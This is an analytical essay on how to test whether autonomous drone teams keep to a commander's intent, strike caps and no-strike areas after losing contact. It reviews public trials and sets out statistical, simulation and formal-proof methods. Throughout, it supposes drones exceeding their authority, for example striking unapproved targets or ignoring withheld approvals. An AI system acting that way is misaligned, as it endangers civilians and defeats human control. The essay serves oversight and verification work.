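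Arkin and colleagues include the commander's intent in their definition of military values, but their initial scale has no number or letter for it. None of the five results that Diller and colleagues report measures it either, though mission accomplishment comes closest. Both methods could help test how a drone behaves near the hospital, but neither has been shown to work for judging whether the team should have saved its last strike for the launcher. The published test also used only one drone, so it couldn't reveal problems between drones.

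### In the Moment

The In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree. Conventional tests compare software's decisions with a known right answer, but the programme's manager, Matt Turek, said in DARPA's (2022) announcement that difficult scenarios don't have one. The programme instead measures how a particular person decides and adjusts the software to decide in the same way. According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the software, and CACI runs the evaluation.

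The first application was military triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for four attributes. Three are how much a person favours patients who weren't to blame for the situation, patients from the person's own unit, and the person's own safety. The fourth is whether the person prefers to search for more patients or stay with those already found. A drone team faces a similar choice when it can either look for the launcher or keep watching the radar.

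CACI's team recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Each participant answered triage questions, which produced a profile. They then saw decisions by software that matched their profile, software that didn't, and unadjusted software, and rated how much they trusted each one. Participants whose decisions were closer to the software's tended to trust it more, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, which explains about 5% of the variation in trust.

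When participants had to choose between matched and unadjusted software, they delegated to the matched version 85% of the time. Because the choice was forced, this doesn't show that they would have delegated to either one in a real emergency. The profiles also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that they measure more than how people answer questions.

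A decision can be wrong even if a trusted person would have made it. The First Geneva Convention allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. Software that copied a medic's preference for his own unit could earn that medic's trust while breaking the law. For the six drones, a match with the commander's habits should count in their favor only when the decision stays within the limits.

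The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation to AI with no human in the loop, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. This seems closer to a drone team out of contact, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains that the new field is cybersecurity. Neither triage nor cybersecurity tests how several aircraft share a purpose after losing contact with one another. Researchers could still borrow the method by giving a commander 50 tactical dilemmas before the mission and checking whether the team resolves similar ones the same way. That would measure the commander's general style, which may differ from the intent for a particular mission.

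### Can a commander give intent to a machine?

Corbett argues that armies should try to give drones the ability to fall back on the commander's intent when jamming cuts their link, as soldiers can when they lose contact. Autonomous drones can fly on without a link, but they follow a rigid plan and can't change their tasks when the mission changes. In his fictional example, isolated drones fly to preset areas, look for enemy equipment from a ranked list and estimate its coordinates. They then fly back towards their operators until the link returns and they can report.

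Every step in that example is an explicit instruction. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of intent to translate for a machine, and he recommends "specific, close-ended tasks". This leaves out the purpose. DARPA's CODORD programme works on a related translation problem. *Teaching AI to understand ethical rules* (Oxford, 2024) describes the programme as an effort to express human intent, laws and norms in logic.

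Scheidt and colleagues, who built the test network for CODE, set a stricter standard. By their definition, an autonomous system must at some point devise and carry out a plan that satisfies the commander's intent, without human help and in circumstances nobody anticipated. When DARPA says that CODE vehicles "retained mission plan intent", it could mean that the vehicles did this, or only that they kept a stored list of tasks. Scheidt and colleagues also explain that no test can cover every case, because opponents react to what the system does. A clever opponent can study the software and invent a series of moves that no random sample of scenarios would include.

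Critics doubt that machines can follow a commander's intent at all. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that machines can't read subtle cues of human intention and raises the problem of accountability. It discusses autonomous weapons in general, but the point about cues also applies to orders. A lieutenant has heard the commander's questions at the briefing and may know from months of working together which risks the commander hates, while the drones have only what somebody loaded into them. On the strictest version of this view, a commander can delegate only explicit tasks and limits, and anything else has to wait for a human.

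A related objection is that machines cannot doubt. Peggy Wu, a researcher at the ASIMOV contractor RTX, told The New Republic that in her field doubt is "more like probability", and that the calculations grow very quickly. A drone could hold fire whenever it estimated less than a 90% chance that a strike would serve the purpose. But its estimate can include only the possibilities that its software represents. If nobody gave drone 4 information about the soldiers marking the landing site, its estimate at 02:04 would not account for them.

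Only some of the disagreement is about facts. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* quotes an American official who told UN talks this year that human judgment in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant". A comparison with human crews could test whether software does better. The article also quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who said that some decisions, above all taking a life, "must remain forever human". Scoring performance could not resolve that objection. The US Military Academy at West Point is testing training software that grades how commanders decide to use an autonomous weapon, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

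Testers could at least find out whether a stated purpose changes what a team does. They would give the team two orders with the same limits, approved targets and priorities but different purposes. One purpose is to get the helicopters through tonight, and the other is to weaken the enemy's air defences before an attack next week. In both runs, the launcher drives to the far end of the box, too far away to hit the helicopters. Under the first order, the team should probably leave the launcher alone and keep watching the route. Under the second, it should destroy the launcher.

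If the team does the same thing in both runs, it is following only its tasks and limits. Diller and colleagues found that their drone took a different route when they changed only the order of its targets, but that order is an explicit instruction rather than a purpose. Testers should also reword each purpose without changing its meaning and check that the team makes the same choice. If the choice changes, the team is reacting to the wording, and two officers who wanted the same thing could get different attacks.

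## What flight trials have shown

Outsiders need to know five things to judge whether a drone team kept to its orders in a trial: how many drones flew, which limits applied, how the crew cut contact, what the instruments recorded and how often the team broke a limit. Public accounts of the main trials since 2018 nearly always give the number of drones but seldom list the limits, and none gives a team's violation rate.

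### Golden Horde's three flights

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme flew its glide bombs together three times. The bombs select from a fixed list of plays, and each carried a radio for communicating with the others, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers.

On 15 December 2020, an F-16 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released two collaborative bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), the bombs established communication with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded before the flight, they identified the jammer as a lower-priority target and jointly selected the two most important ones. An improper software load then prevented the new coordinates from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs hit a preset fail-safe point.

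Inside Defense reported instead that the bombs ranked GPS jammers above the destinations loaded before launch. Both accounts could be true if the jammer ranked above the fail-safe point but below the best two targets. Without the target list and the rules, outsiders can't check whether the ranking was correct.

The team fixed the software and checked it in simulations that included the real hardware before the next flight, on 19 February 2021. This time an F-16 released four bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) reports that the bombs found a target that appeared during the flight, "followed the predetermined rules of engagement", divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

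This claim comes closer than any other from these trials to what the six drones would have to show. But the laboratory didn't publish the rules, so it is unclear whether the rules ever stopped the bombs from doing anything. The December rule seems to have ranked targets. Such a rule is much easier to follow than one that forbids an attack beside a hospital, and following it doesn't show that the bombs would obey a prohibition.

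It is also unclear whether a human had approved the new target that the bombs found in February, or only that type of target. The distinction matters because the six drones had to leave their second radar alone when it switched on at 01:40. The laboratory calls its bombs semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use approved plays, but the Pentagon's directive defines the term differently.

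On 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A ground station joined the bombs' network and sent them a new high-priority target in flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Two bombs then attacked one target together, and two others each attacked a separate target at coordinated times. The laboratory didn't report what the remaining two did.

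The new order on that flight arrived over a working link, so the flight did not test loss of contact. None of the three announcements describes the crew cutting the radio link between the bombs. The jammer in the first test interfered with satellite navigation, which is a separate problem from losing contact.

### Why a fallback point needs approval

In the December flight, the bombs' joint decision had no effect on where they landed. A tester who scored only the decision would have recorded a pass. Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, said he was "very pleased" with the test and praised the networked parts. TWZ's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun With Air Force* called it "not a complete success". Both judgements are fair, because Stockbridge was judging the decision and TWZ was judging where the bombs landed.

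A drone without valid orders can circle or fly home, but a glide bomb has to come down somewhere, so its fallback point is effectively a target. Planners should approve that point as they would any other target, with a separate estimate of civilian harm and a check against the no-strike list. On a test range the point is presumably empty ground, but in combat someone has to confirm that it is empty.

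Suppose the six drones' munitions all have a disused quarry as their fallback point, and the ground crew makes the same loading error on drones 1 and 4, which hold the team's two permitted strikes. Drone 1 attacks the radar, drone 4 attacks the launcher, and both munitions land in the quarry. The team has used both strikes without damaging anything. If the software marks a target as destroyed once a drone has attacked it, all six drones will also record both targets as destroyed, and they may stop watching them before the helicopters cross.

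The quarry may also stop being a safe choice during the mission. If civilians take shelter beside it at 01:18 and headquarters updates the no-strike list, the drone's planner will have the new list, but the munition may still carry the old coordinates.

A munition may be unable to reach a safe fallback point. One that glides eight metres forward for every metre it falls can travel at most 4 km from a height of 500 metres. If it has no valid target at that height and the fallback point is 6 km away, it will land somewhere nobody chose. Planners therefore need a fallback point for each part of the route.

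Testers can cause the fault by blocking the message between the team's software and the munition's navigation system, early in the glide on one run and late on another. They should record which target the team selected, which coordinates the munition received and where it landed. They should also check what outcome the other drones have recorded for the target.

### CODE's "mission plan intent"

DARPA's CODE programme, which built software for drone teams operating under jamming, staged larger tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. After a human commander gave them objectives, the aircraft searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defences, including some targets that appeared without warning.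 The scenario denied them communications and GPS.

In February 2019, six propeller-driven TigerSharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft made four demonstration runs at Yuma. The crew switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures during the runs. DARPA (2019) reported that the swarm met its objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

Together, the two events are probably the best public evidence that a team of real aircraft can keep working without its operator. The only evidence on whether the team kept to its limits is one phrase from DARPA. It wrote in 2018 that when communications failed, the vehicles "retained mission plan intent" so that they could accomplish their objectives without live human direction.

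According to DARPA's account of the 2019 runs, teams with CODE could share data and adapt to new targets and threats when they lost their link, whereas older drones had gone back to their last programmed mission. J. C. Ledé, an adviser at the Air Force Research Laboratory, called the approach "play-based tactics", so much of this adapting may have been choosing among prepared behaviours. The aircraft probably kept pursuing the commander's objectives and changed which of them did what.

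That claim is about completing the mission. A team could keep to its objectives throughout and still attack a radar that nobody had approved. To support a claim that the team stayed within its authority, DARPA would have to report how many of the unexpected targets the mission rules allowed it to attack, how many they didn't, and what the team did about each. Neither announcement gives these counts or the number of commands that the Watchdog, the computer that filtered commands to the autopilot, had to block.

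There may well be enough data for a partial answer, since the test network recorded positions and the Watchdog handled every command. The Navy took over CODE's software in 2019. Technical papers from the programme could contain figures that DARPA left out of its announcements.

It is also unclear how completely the tests cut contact. DARPA wrote that the aircraft worked together "with minimal communication", so they exchanged at least some messages. Defense One's *The US Military’s Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* describes the general idea as finding small gaps in the jamming to send short bursts of essential data. The article raises doubts about whether an armed drone with such a limited link could send a commander enough information to make an informed choice.

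At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte picture of a suspected launcher takes more than 13 minutes to arrive. By then, a launcher driving at 10 metres per second could be 8 km away. The commander might still say yes, and the log would record a human approval based on an outdated picture.

The TigerShark also stood in for much faster aircraft. DARPA put its speed and performance at about a tenth of those of the aircraft meant to carry CODE, and scaled down the simulated threats to match. Boundaries around real places can't be scaled down in this way. An aircraft ten times as fast covers ten times the distance while its monitor reacts, and its turn radius at the same bank angle is a hundred times as large. If a team of TigerSharks stayed clear of a 500-metre circle, that would therefore be little evidence that a team of jets with the same software could do so.

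### Boundaries in Skyborg, new models in AUKUS

The Air Force's Skyborg programme did report on a specific limit, geo-fences. Its software, meant to fly many kinds of uncrewed aircraft, made three flights on Kratos UTAP-22 jets from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida between 29 April and 5 May 2021, according to Scott (2021). On the first flight, which lasted two hours and ten minutes, the Air Force Research Laboratory said a single aircraft responded to commands while "reacting to geo-fences". Crews in the air and on the ground monitored it. Less than two months later, the software flew on a larger jet, the MQ-20 Avenger.

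On 26 October 2021, two Avenger drones flew for several hours at Edwards Air Force Base in California while exchanging data with each other. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag* reports that they "stayed within specified geo-fences". A ground station monitored both.

A range's radar could at least confirm or refute the claim that the Avengers stayed inside their fences. The claim's value depends on how often they came near a fence, and on whether the autonomy software or something else turned them away. Two aircraft circling in the middle of a large box would also have stayed inside it. The result would have been far more informative if it had included the closest approach to the fence and the commands the software gave just before it.

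A geofence limits each aircraft separately, so the October flight couldn't show how the pair would handle a shared cap. The Air Force also didn't report cutting the link between the two aircraft. Skyborg has since ended, and the Air Force Research Laboratory passed its work to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.

AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has tested drone teams that watch without striking. In April 2023, drones from the three countries formed a swarm to detect and track military targets at Upavon in Wiltshire, according to the U.K. Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports that the partners retrained AI models while the drones were in the air and exchanged models between countries.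 The Engineer's *AUKUS demonstrates military autonomy and AI sensing systems* describes a later trial in which several drones from each country shared airspace while a joint team retrained the drones' AI and sent it back to them.

Retraining in flight is useful if the enemy has repainted its vehicles, but the drone then lands with different software from the version testers examined before take-off. Even if testers found that the old detector mistook 5% of lorries for the launcher, they would still have to measure the new one's error rate.

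Jamming could interrupt the update too. Suppose drones 1 to 3 receive a new model and drones 4 to 6 keep the old one. A drone with two no-strike lists can protect every place on either list, but a drone with two models can't simply follow the more cautious one, because each may be more cautious about different vehicles. It could hold fire unless both models recognise the launcher, but only if it has room to store both. The AUKUS announcements mainly cover sensing and model sharing, and give no figures for breaches of mission limits.

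### Missile shots with an operator in charge

Since 2025, the most prominent trials have involved fighter-sized drones. Of America's two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Their makers run the first tests. The Air Force then evaluates the aircraft independently at Edwards, and a unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada assesses how to use them in operations, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025). The evaluators at Edwards would be well placed to measure violations because they don't sell the aircraft.

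The missile that the YFQ-44A fired in July 2026 at a target that existed only as data was inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Airforce Technology) reports that in November, after similar preparatory flights, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile, an AIM-120, from its internal weapons bay over the Navy's China Lake range. That target was also digital, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026).

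Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has fired on a real target, in a trial that its developer, Boeing (2025), announced that December. An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took charge of one MQ-28. A crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked a jet-powered target drone and shared the data with the E-7A and the MQ-28. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the target with an AIM-120. The approval and the target data came from different aircraft, so the trial tested a longer chain than the American shots did. However, it involved only one armed drone and one target, and the link was working.

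A year later, Boeing announced that an MQ-28 had dropped a Small Diameter Bomb, the type that Golden Horde modified, at Point Mugu in California. A Boeing operator at the ground station authorised the release, according to Panorama's *Il drone da combattimento di Boeing supera un nuovo test*. New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* reports that the bomb landed on target. But UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*, relaying Defense News, notes that Boeing didn't give a date for the test or state whether the bomb hit. Checking whether a strike stayed out of a no-strike area starts with the point of impact, so New Atlas' claim shouldn't count as evidence until Boeing publishes where the bomb landed.

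Boeing also emphasised that the MQ-28 could not release its bomb until the operator authorised it. An authorised release can't demonstrate this, because an aircraft that ignored approvals and fired at every good target would have produced the same video. Better evidence would come from a run in which the target is in perfect position, the operator withholds approval and the aircraft doesn't fire. In another useful run, the crew would cut the link just after approval and cancel the attack a few seconds later. The Air Force's and Boeing's announcements don't mention any such runs.

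Larger groups are only now taking part in exercises. On 3 December 2026, the Air Force confirmed that Collaborative Combat Aircraft had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force. Flight trackers showed two of each type landing in Florida (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Nellis unit had said that the first lessons would include "does the radio work properly?" and whether the button he pushes to say "target" works. Such basic checks are sensible for a first exercise, but they show that the programme is still far from testing four aircraft that have lost their radios.

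### Three drones and three inflatable tanks

The newest strike demonstrations use small, cheap drones. In early 2026 the Pentagon released a video of one soldier overseeing three armed drones as they attacked three targets at once. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) calls it probably the first documented lethal attack of its kind, because the drones carried live warheads. The targets were inflatable tanks at a National Guard base in Florida. The operator chose the targets, and Auterion software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach, according to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*.

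Auterion gave another demonstration on a farm in Maryland, according to RTVI's *Bloomberg*, which summarises an August 2026 Bloomberg report. Five quadcopters formed a V. An operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone a different part of it. The drones, carrying chalk, then flew into its sides one after another. Auterion is one of 27 companies in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme for autonomous drone swarms, and had another round of tests due in September.

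Neither demonstration did much to test whether the drones would stay within the operator's authority. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 200 metres in ten seconds, so an approval has almost no time to go out of date. The operator had also picked every target. The Maryland run does raise the question of how to count strikes. Five drones hitting one tank could count as one strike or five, and a team capped at two strikes would pass only if they counted as one.

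Chip.pl also reports that if the operator's link fails completely, each drone will pursue its assigned task by itself. This works well for a strike cap if the assignments stay fixed, because each drone then has something like a quota of one. But the software also lets the drones organise attacks among themselves by priority. If drone 2 takes over drone 1's tank just as their radios fail, both may attack it. A drone that has lost contact will also continue with a task the operator has since cancelled, because it never receives the cancellation.

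Testers could examine both cases in an afternoon, using chalk instead of explosives. They would cut the links between the drones halfway through a reassignment on some runs, and on others have the operator cancel one target just after the jamming starts. The public record of the Florida test consists of the Pentagon's video and press coverage, which mention neither case and cite no official test report. The video shows three hits and leaves out anything the drones tried to do but could not.

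### Why combat reports are weaker evidence

Combat tests drones against real jamming, decoys and enemies, and on a scale no range can match. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology had made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. He said that hundreds of attacks had used automatic target recognition, and that a person still has to confirm any target the AI selects.

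Most of those strikes were probably made by single drones, since Auterion still expected in February that its swarm software would first be used in combat in the coming months, according to Chip.pl. A drone working alone can't break a group-level limit by losing contact with teammates. The total also comes from a company that sells the software.

A more basic problem is that nobody can compare what the operator approved with what the drone hit. An attack drone usually destroys its log on impact. It could send the log home before then, but not through jamming, so evidence is scarcest for the minutes when the drone was out of contact, which are the ones worth studying. The crew on a test range knows which vehicle is the launcher and which is the lorry, but at the front the only witnesses may be enemy soldiers.

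The public is also less likely to hear about breaches than successes. Units and companies have reasons to publish good footage, and a wrong strike in a battle with artillery and hundreds of other drones may never be traced to its source. Suppose that 1% of 6,000 strikes, or 60, hit something nobody had approved. If outsiders learned of only one in 20 of those, they would know of three and estimate the rate at 0.05%.

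One well-documented combat report of an attack on an unapproved target would establish that a system can exceed its authority, and would give testers a case to recreate. Reports of thousands of strikes with no known breach establish much less, unless someone checked those strikes for breaches.

### Claims, measurements and gaps

None of these accounts gives a violation rate for a group or describes a trial that split a team in two and then added up what both halves had done. Unpublished test reports may contain such figures, so a gap in the last column means only that the public accounts lack the information.

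| Trial | Claim | Reported result | Not in the public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde, 2020–21 | The bombs followed preset rules of engagement | Two bombs hit a fallback point; four struck several targets at coordinated times; six took part with a new target sent from the ground | The rules, miss distances, any flight with the radios between bombs cut |
| CODE, 2018–19 | The aircraft "retained mission plan intent" without contact | Up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft in 2018; four runs with six real and up to 14 virtual ones in 2019 | The mission limits, attempted and completed violations, the length of each loss of contact |
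| Skyborg, 2021 | The aircraft stayed within geo-fences | A series of flights with one aircraft, then a flight of several hours with two | Closest approach to a fence, any loss of contact |
| AUKUS, from 2023 | Drones from three countries worked as a swarm with AI retrained in flight | Detection and tracking of military targets | Violations of mission limits, error rates before and after retraining |
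| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, 2025–26 | Only a human operator decides to release a weapon | One missile shot by each type, both at digital targets | Runs with approval withheld, cancelled or cut off |
| MQ-28, 2025–26 | The aircraft releases weapons only after authorisation | One target drone destroyed and one bomb dropped | The bomb's point of impact, runs with approval withheld |
| Auterion's demonstrations, 2026 | Each drone continues its task if the operator's link fails | Three targets hit by three drones; one tank hit by five | Runs with links cut during a reassignment or before a cancellation |
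| Auterion's drones in Ukraine | About 6,000 autonomous strikes | The company's own total | Approvals compared with impacts, the share flown by teams or out of contact |

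## How much testing a claim of compliance needs

None of the public trials has a published violation rate. Even a trial with no violations would be limited evidence of compliance, and its strength would depend on how many runs the crew flew, how similar those runs were and whether anyone has changed the software since.

### The arithmetic of clean runs

If a team breaks a limit in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

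$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a team completes n test runs without breaking a limit, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is close to 3/n once n reaches about 20, so halving the bound takes twice as many runs. DARPA's CODE programme made four demonstration runs in 2019, but DARPA didn't report whether all four stayed within limits. Even if they did, a team that breaks a limit in half its runs would have a 1 in 16 chance of the same result.

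Showing a violation rate below 1% takes 299 runs with no violations, or 473 with one. After each violation, a crew may be tempted to change the software and start counting again. If the changes do nothing and the true rate stays at 5%, any given series of 60 runs has a 5% chance of being clean, but a crew that keeps starting over will eventually get a clean series, so the report has to include the failed ones too.

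Testers can learn more from each run by recording margins, such as robustness scores, instead of passes and failures. Suppose the impacts in 60 runs land on average 400 metres outside the no-strike area, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. A violation would be four standard deviations from the mean, which happens about three times in 100,000 under a normal distribution. But 60 runs can't show that the distribution is still normal that far from the mean. Violations caused by a wrong hospital position in the boundary file, for example, wouldn't follow it.

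The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions the crew flew. If the team split in 60 of 300 clean runs, the bound for missions with a split is 5%, not 1%. An enemy can make splits more common by adding jammers. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, warns that adversaries and field conditions can undermine assurance that rests on testing alone.

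### Six drones in one run

Sixty runs with six drones each should not be counted as 360 independent tests. For the strike cap, each run gives only one result, the team's total. For the hospital rule, each drone has its own result, but all six share the same software, map, jammer and wind. If the map is wrong, they may all fail together.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With $n$ runs, $m$ drones in each and a correlation $\rho$ between drones in the same run, the number of independent tests is about

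$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 60 runs of six drones, a correlation of 0 between drones in the same run gives 360 independent tests and an upper bound of 0.8% on the violation rate. A correlation of 0.5 gives the equivalent of about 103 tests and a bound of 2.9%, and a correlation of 1 gives 60 tests and a bound of 5%. A series with no violations gives no information about whether violations cluster, so the safe choice is to count each run as one test.

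Runs can also depend on each other. Ten flights in one afternoon with the same files are closer to one test of those files than to ten. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots in general, advises against pooling evidence without considering dependence and shared causes of failure.

### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose version 1 of the drones' software has flown 300 clean runs. The developers then change how the drones merge their strike counts after regaining contact, and version 2 flies 20 clean runs. The bound from version 2's runs alone is 14%. The old runs are still some evidence about version 2, but how much depends on what the change could have affected, which the developers may not know.

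Differential testing is one way to find out whether the result from the 300 flights still holds for version 2. It compares the outputs of similar programs and treats any difference as a possible fault. The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists it among the methods testers can use. The crew can feed the recorded sensor data from the flights to both versions. The old result carries over for any flight in which version 2 gives the same commands throughout. Once a command differs, the rest of that recording is no longer useful, because the drone would have flown somewhere else and seen other things, so a simulator has to continue the run from there.

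Parts that the update left alone keep more of their evidence, such as a watchdog on a separate computer whose inputs haven't changed.

### 203 ways to split a team

At any moment, the six drones may form anything from one group to six isolated drones. Of the 203 possible groupings, one has a single group, 31 have two groups, 90 have three, 65 have four, 15 have five and one has six.

Six drones can split into two or more groups in 202 ways. If each split could begin in any of 60 minutes, that makes 12,120 cases. Ten arrangements of the targets and five kinds of weather raise the total to 606,000. At 90 minutes per run, flying them all would take more than a century without a break. This count assumes that any two drones in the same group can both send to and receive from each other. If messages can get through in one direction only, the six drones have 30 one-way links, which can be up or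 down in more than a billion combinations.

Many of these cases are equivalent. If all six drones were interchangeable, only the sizes of the groups would matter, leaving 11 cases. With quotas, drone 1 may strike the radar and drone 4 the launcher, so those two differ from each other and from the rest. If the other four are alike, 38 cases remain. Whether those four are alike needs checking, since one might have an older radio.

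Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs further by covering combinations of only a few settings at a time. With 38 splits, six starting times, ten target arrangements and five kinds of weather, there are 11,400 full combinations, but 380 well-chosen runs include every pair of settings at least once. That many runs is feasible in a simulator, but they may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

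### Searching a simulator for the worst case

Random simulation finds rare faults slowly. If the team breaks the hospital rule once in 10,000 missions, testers need 10,000 simulated missions on average to see it once. A search program can find the fault in fewer simulations by using the margin as a guide. It changes the wind, the jammer's position or the launcher's route a little, keeps the changes that bring the predicted impact closer to the hospital, and repeats.

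Engineers developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft collision-avoidance software. In this method, a search program picks a disturbance at each step. It gains points for causing a violation and loses points for picking unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find violations that could plausibly happen in operation. These are more useful to a developer than violations that require extreme conditions.

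The Range Adversarial Planning Tool from Johns Hopkins APL searches for scenarios where a small change alters a drone's behaviour, for example where moving the jammer 200 metres makes it attack instead of hold. Crews can use their few live flights on these scenarios, because a small error in the simulator could reverse the result.

These searches can find examples of failures, but they don't measure how often failures occur. If a search finds nothing, the software may be sound, or the search may have missed the conditions that cause failures. For example, if the simulator doesn't model one-way radio losses, the search could run for a year without revealing the fault those losses cause.

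### Estimating a small rate

Testers who need a violation rate can use rare-event sampling. In one version, called splitting, they save a simulation when it gets close to a violation and restart it from that point many times with new random winds and message delays.

In an invented example, the testers run 1,000 simulated missions. In 100 of them, a drone's predicted impact point comes within 200 metres of the no-strike area. They restart from those moments 1,000 times, and 80 of the new runs come within 100 metres. Another 1,000 restarts from there produce 50 violations. The estimated rate is

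$$0.10\times0.08\times0.05=0.0004,$$

or one mission in 2,500. An ordinary sample of 3,000 missions would contain about one violation, which is too few for a useful estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 63,000 missions to match the precision of this one, provided that the restarted runs are nearly independent.

The measured violation rate depends on the mix of missions in the simulator. Suppose nearly all violations happen when the launcher parks close to the hospital. If 1% of simulated launchers park there and 4% of those missions end in a violation, the overall rate is about 0.04%, as in the example. An enemy who notices the pattern will park every launcher there and raise the rate to 4%. Testers should therefore report the rate for each dangerous condition separately and let the commander judge how often the enemy will create that condition.

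### Checking the simulator against flight

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has written that digital models must be paired with live data that validates and updates them. The manual also requires testers to validate any simulation they use to complement live data, focusing on how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings.

The comparison is more convincing if testers run the simulator's predictions before the flight. Suppose the simulator produces a range that should contain each drone's closest approach to a boundary 90% of the time. Over 20 flights, about 18 results should fall inside the range. If only 12 do, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, because an accurate one would get 12 or fewer less than once in 2,000 sets of 20 flights.

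A simulator can match typical flights but not extreme ones, so the crew should also fly some of the worst cases the search found. If real and simulated impact points differ by up to 60 metres in those flights, a simulated run with a margin of 40 metres isn't a safe pass. The simulated radio needs to be compared separately with a real one under jamming.

### Proof for a team of any size

A formal proof covers every case its assumptions allow, which no number of test flights can do. The quotas from the six-drone mission are simple enough to prove by hand.

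Let $x_i$ be the number of strikes that drone $i$ has made, $q_i$ the number it may still make, and $m$ the number of strike rights in messages on their way between drones. The claim is that at every moment

$$\sum_i(x_i+q_i)+m\le2.$$

The total is two at launch. When a drone fires, its $q_i$ falls by one and its $x_i$ rises by one, so the total stays the same. When it sends a right to another drone, $q_i$ falls by one and $m$ rises by one. When the right arrives, $m$ falls by one and the receiving drone's $q$ rises by one. If jamming destroys the message, the total falls. No step can raise the total, so the team can't make more than two strikes. The argument doesn't depend on the number of drones or their grouping, so it covers all 203 cases and also a team of 60.

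For more complicated behaviour, engineers use a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. This is difficult for large teams because the combinations of states multiply. If each drone has ten possible states, six drones have a million combinations and 20 have $10^{20}$. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) identifies this growth as an obstacle to checking swarms by conventional methods.

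*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes how to look for a cutoff, a team size such that a rule that holds up to that size also holds for every larger team. If the cutoff is four, checking teams of up to four is enough for a team of 400. The method handles rules about what each agent knows as well as what happens over time, and it works regardless of which agents can communicate. But some designs have no cutoff. According to the survey, Kouvaros and Lomuscio also developed a way to inject faults into a model of a swarm and find what ratio of faulty to working robots matters.

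*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses a program that solves logical constraints to check whether any number of agents can reach a forbidden state. One example is a rule that two agents may never be in a restricted area together. In another, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a robot cannon. The second example is close to a military team, but it illustrates the method and does not check real drone software.

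### What the proofs take for granted

The quota proof holds even if the radio loses or delays messages, but each message must count only once. If drone 5 receives the same transfer twice and accepts both copies, the total rises to three and the proof fails. The proof also requires that each drone give up its right before release and keep a record of this that survives a restart, and that no enemy can forge a transfer.

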